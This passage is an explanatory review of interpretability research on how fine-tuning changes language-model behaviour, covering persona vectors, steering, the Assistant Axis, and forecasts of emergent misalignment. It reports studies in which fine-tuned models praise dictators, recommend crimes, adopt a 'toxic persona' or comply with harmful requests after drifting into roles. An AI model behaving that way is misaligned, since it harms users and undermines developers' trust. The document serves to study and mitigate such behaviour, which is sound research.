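Gurnee and colleagues reply that probing for quantities they had chosen in advance went badly. They had not thought to separate the line width from the current character count, or expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. They made progress after looking at features found by a training procedure that was not set up to look for line breaks. Ten of these features track the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and together they closely reproduce the curve.

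The reply is only partly convincing. The researchers say they found dozens of features vaguely connected with line breaks and couldn't tell them apart until they tested them on text with known counts and widths. The unsupervised method found candidates, but people still had to work out what each one measured. T-Tech had similar trouble in open models, where automatically written descriptions often missed the features' connection with position.

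Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* why a curve can be hard to recognise from such features. A sparse autoencoder may represent the curve with a compact group of features that spans all of it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In the second case, nothing shows that the features belong to the same curve. Engels and colleagues automatically ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features, and their three circles, for days, months and years, came 9th, 28th and 15th. But they had already picked out those circles by eye, and they could not say why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

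The choice of task also helped, because line breaking has a correct answer, a computer can calculate the whole numbers behind it for any text, and the model has seen many examples of it. Gurnee and colleagues recommend such tasks because their mechanisms are likely to be cleaner. They also found similar curves for the rows and columns of tables. But when a model refuses a request or recommends a treatment, nobody can list the relevant quantities in advance or sort the activations by their true values. For the parts of line breaking that depend on meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, they used features alone, with no geometric account.

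They also say that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time, and they present their result more as proof that such an explanation can be found than as a general method for finding one. The work explained one small skill in one model, and left out how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. With that much work needed, a developer could examine a few important behaviours this way, but not most of the decisions a language model makes.

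## Forecasting how fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour

Developers often adapt a trained language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with suitable answers. This changes the model's weights, which can also change its answers on subjects the examples never mention. Several groups find one direction in representation space for a trait, such as flattery, and use a model's movement along it to forecast how its behaviour will change. This approach is less detailed than Gurnee and colleagues' analysis of line breaks.

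### Broad changes from narrow training

The best-known case comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no indication that the code was unsafe. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this broad change emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content.

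How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) replicated the basic effect in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. In their open 32-billion-parameter model, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% in the original work. The result for the security-course control has replicated less well. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, training on the insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the same code with an educational purpose led to 4.5% to 8.0%.

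### A trait as a direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and hallucination (making up facts) as directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find one. A language model writes pairs of instructions from a short description of the trait, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of instruction. For each answer, researchers average the activations over all its tokens in one layer. They take these from the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. The persona vector is the difference between the two group averages:

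*v* = average of *a* over answers with the trait − average of *a* over answers without it.

They repeat this for different layers and keep the vector that changes the model's behaviour most when they add it to the activations.

The position of any answer along this direction is its projection,

*s* = *a*·*v* / ‖*v*‖.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the group averages are (5, 6) with the trait and (2, 2) without it. Then *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *s* is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second.

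| Answer | Activations | Projection *s* | Distance from the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the trait | (5, 6) | 7.8 | +2.5 |
| Average without the trait | (2, 2) | 2.8 | −2.5 |
| One answer before fine-tuning | (4, 3) | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Answer to the same question afterwards | (6, 4) | 6.8 | +1.5 |

The last column gives each answer's signed distance from the border halfway between the two averages, with the sign showing which side the answer is on. The projection therefore reduces the whole layer to one dimension, much as the distance to the border between 3 and 8 did for the digit classifier. Unlike a principal component, the persona vector depends on how the researchers grouped the answers.

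Fine-tuning moved the example answer by (2, 1), a distance of 2.24, with a component of 2.0 along the persona vector. A change of (4, −3) would have been more than twice as large but would have left *s* at 4.8. If that change made the model behave differently, the projection would not show the difference.

### Forecasting from the training data

Researchers can use the same calculation before training to forecast its effect. They compare the projections of the training answers with those of the model's own answers. If the training answers average 7.0 and the model's own average 4.8, the projection difference is +2.2, and they would expect training to push the model towards the trait. The textbook recommends this comparison for finding individual training examples that ordinary content filters miss.

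*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, explains why the forecast might work. Fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream for every input. If that vector points along *v*, the model moves towards the trait on every subject, including those missing from the training data. The paper argues that training on insecure code could not plausibly have given a model new ways to reach hostile answers about medicine or dinner invitations, so the model must already have had them.

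Some evidence suggests that these directions exist before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors extracted early in a model's initial training still changed the behaviour of the finished model. This does not show that a particular fine-tuning run will move the model along these directions.

Drake and Eberstadt found a case where it did not. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. One was LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The other updated every weight. They measured the cosine between the average change in the activations and a direction for misaligned behaviour.

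| Training method | Cosine with the misaligned direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA at low ranks | +0.17 (at rank 1) | 3.4% |
| All weights | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The direction of movement matched the behaviour in both cases, so projection worked well as a measurement after training. But a forecast based only on the original model and the training data would have been the same for both runs, even though they moved in opposite directions. The cosines are also small. A cosine of 0.17 means only about 3% of the squared length of the movement was along the direction being measured.

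Nadaf tried to improve on this by using the first step of training. He measured how far that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change after up to 375 steps. However, most of this correlation came from identifying questions on which the model's preferences shift easily under any training. A first step on harmless conversations pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code, so the method would be a poor way to decide which datasets are dangerous.

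### Forecasting which questions are affected

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used another forecasting method that needs no persona vector. They measured the cosine distance from each test question to the average of the training questions, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four training datasets. The test questions were 822 real user prompts that a small model had answered harmfully when instructed to be evil. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored how harmful each answer from the fine-tuned models was.

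Questions closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Distance can therefore forecast how harmful the answers to new questions will be, but the correlation probably overstates how well this would work for any one question, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Many other layers showed the same pattern.

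For the three datasets of bad advice, more open-ended questions also lay closer to the training data, and such questions leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset showed no strong relation between open-endedness and distance, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

The distance depends only on the questions in the training data. A dataset with the same questions and good answers would have the same average distance, so the method can forecast where behaviour is likely to change but not whether the change will be harmful. Among paraphrases of eight questions, distance also had almost no consistent relation to how harmful the answers became. Li and colleagues got better results, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42, from a direction fitted to the scores of each fine-tuned model, but this requires training the model first.

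Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report that activations before fine-tuning can predict alignment scores afterwards.

### Steering along the direction

To test whether a persona vector affects behaviour, researchers add it to the residual stream while the model writes:

*h* → *h* + α*v*.

This is called steering. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. According to the textbook, steering towards "evil" makes a model's advice slightly less ethical at low strengths and openly harmful at higher ones, and steering towards sycophancy or hallucination has similarly gradual effects. The effect may reverse if α becomes too large. These results show that the direction can control the trait, but fine-tuning might produce the same trait in another way.

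Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning. The steering already moves the activations towards the trait, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce that shift. The developer stops steering after training.

In an independent test of preventative steering, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on data showing a trait raised how often they expressed it from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but only partially suppressed the trait. Each result comes from a single training run.

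Nadaf got a much stronger result by removing several directions at once. He extracted a small group of persona directions from the model before fine-tuning, then removed the activations' components along them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. The experiment shows that learning depended on these directions, but it does not provide a way to teach the intended behaviour without the side effects.

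Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. The increase appeared in three training runs, and steering along random directions did not cause it. They conclude that the persona was only part of what the model had learned from this data. Another possible explanation, based on the reasoning behind preventative steering, is that the weights had to change more to fit the data because steering pulled the activations away from the trait. In either case, a direction that reduces a trait when subtracted from a finished model may increase it when subtracted during training.

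### A map of many personas

A persona vector measures one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead mapped 275 characters in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to play every character, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster, and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the activations separately for answers in which the model fully became the character and answers in which it still identified as an AI. They then applied PCA to the averages.

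The first component separated fantastical and theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, from roles close to the usual AI assistant, such as reviewers and analysts. It ordered the roles nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' normal assistant persona lay almost at one end of this component but near the middle of the others. Keeping full and partial role-playing separate may have contributed to this by putting the difference between a character and an AI into the data. The later components were harder to interpret and varied more between models.

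Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. Like a persona vector, it is a difference of means, and it closely resembles the first principal component. They recommend this definition over PCA because the first component might represent something else in another model.

To see whether position on the axis predicts behaviour, the researchers had a model play a role and answer a harmless question, measured the answer's position, and then made a harmful request. They used 2,750 different openings and 440 harmful requests. The farther the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so a straight line through the data would explain 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character. An angel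 and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Models close to the assistant end rarely complied, so a model's position predicted non-compliance better than compliance. This may not hold for fine-tuned models, because a model trained on bad medical advice could give it in the assistant's normal voice and hardly move along the axis. Lu and colleagues studied changes during conversations, and suggest using the map to track the effects of training in future work.

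In the researchers' conversation experiments, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. The researchers also tested an intervention that set a minimum position τ on the axis and, whenever an activation's projection fell below it, moved the activation along the axis to raise the projection to τ. With τ at 3, a projection of 2.2 would rise to 3 and one of 4 would stay the same. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned harmful roles, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. They chose the best settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on others.

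### Forecasting from behaviour alone

Any forecast based on activations should be compared with one based on behaviour. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. If *p* is the rate on the training subject and *q* the rate on another, their results roughly followed

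Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Each pair of subjects has its own constants α and β. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers 50% of the time on medicine would do so about 31% of the time on the other subject, and a model at 84% on medicine would be at about 54%.

Mukherjee and colleagues checked the rule by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. It typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. One model's unsafe behaviour also spread from sports to medical questions much less than the others' did. The rule needs no access to activations, but it does need the fine-tuned model's behaviour on at least one subject. A projection of the training data is available before that behaviour can be measured,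 so it could be useful even if it were less accurate.

The same experiments raise doubts about using steering to explain how a trait spreads. Training only a model's last three layers made unsafe behaviour spread less than training only the first three, for all ten pairs of subjects. Steering, tested on one of the models, worked best in the middle layers, and how much its effects spread to other subjects did not change consistently with depth. The layer where a direction controls a trait most strongly is therefore not necessarily the layer where training makes the trait spread.

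### Choosing and scoring the trait

Researchers can extract a persona vector only for a trait that someone has described, so a developer who checks for evil, sycophancy and hallucination may not notice that a model has become careless about privacy. Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem by finding features without a list of traits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one to find the feature that most strongly steered a model towards misalignment. As with the line-break features, people still had to interpret it, and the researchers named it "toxic persona" after seeing that it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters.

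Another language model, the judge, usually assigns the score for a trait. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, which leaves considerable room for disagreement. Drake and Eberstadt asked only whether each answer was misaligned, and their judge agreed with them on all 100 answers they checked. Such agreement is easier to reach when most answers are clearly harmless. Nadaf noticed that his judge used only about ten different scores, so counting answers below a cut-off of 30 mostly meant counting how often the judge gave one particular score.

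### One direction, several causes

A persona vector contains every difference between the two groups of answers, including any that have little to do with the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that these vectors may partly overlap with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In most of its tests, steering against an unwanted trait also made the model safer, but steering against sycophancy in a Llama model did not. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that such side effects were common across 67 behaviours in three models. They were often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour could affect a second even if steering the second had little effect on the first.

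Misalignment may not be a single trait. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Two models could therefore move the same distance along an average "misaligned" direction even if different features changed in each.

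Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. The two directions were almost at right angles. Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

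They also argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona, because models merely instructed to be evil did not become less harmful as questions got farther from the training data. That was true on average across four models, but the results varied widely. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. For that model at least, the pattern does not distinguish a persona from the effect of the training data.
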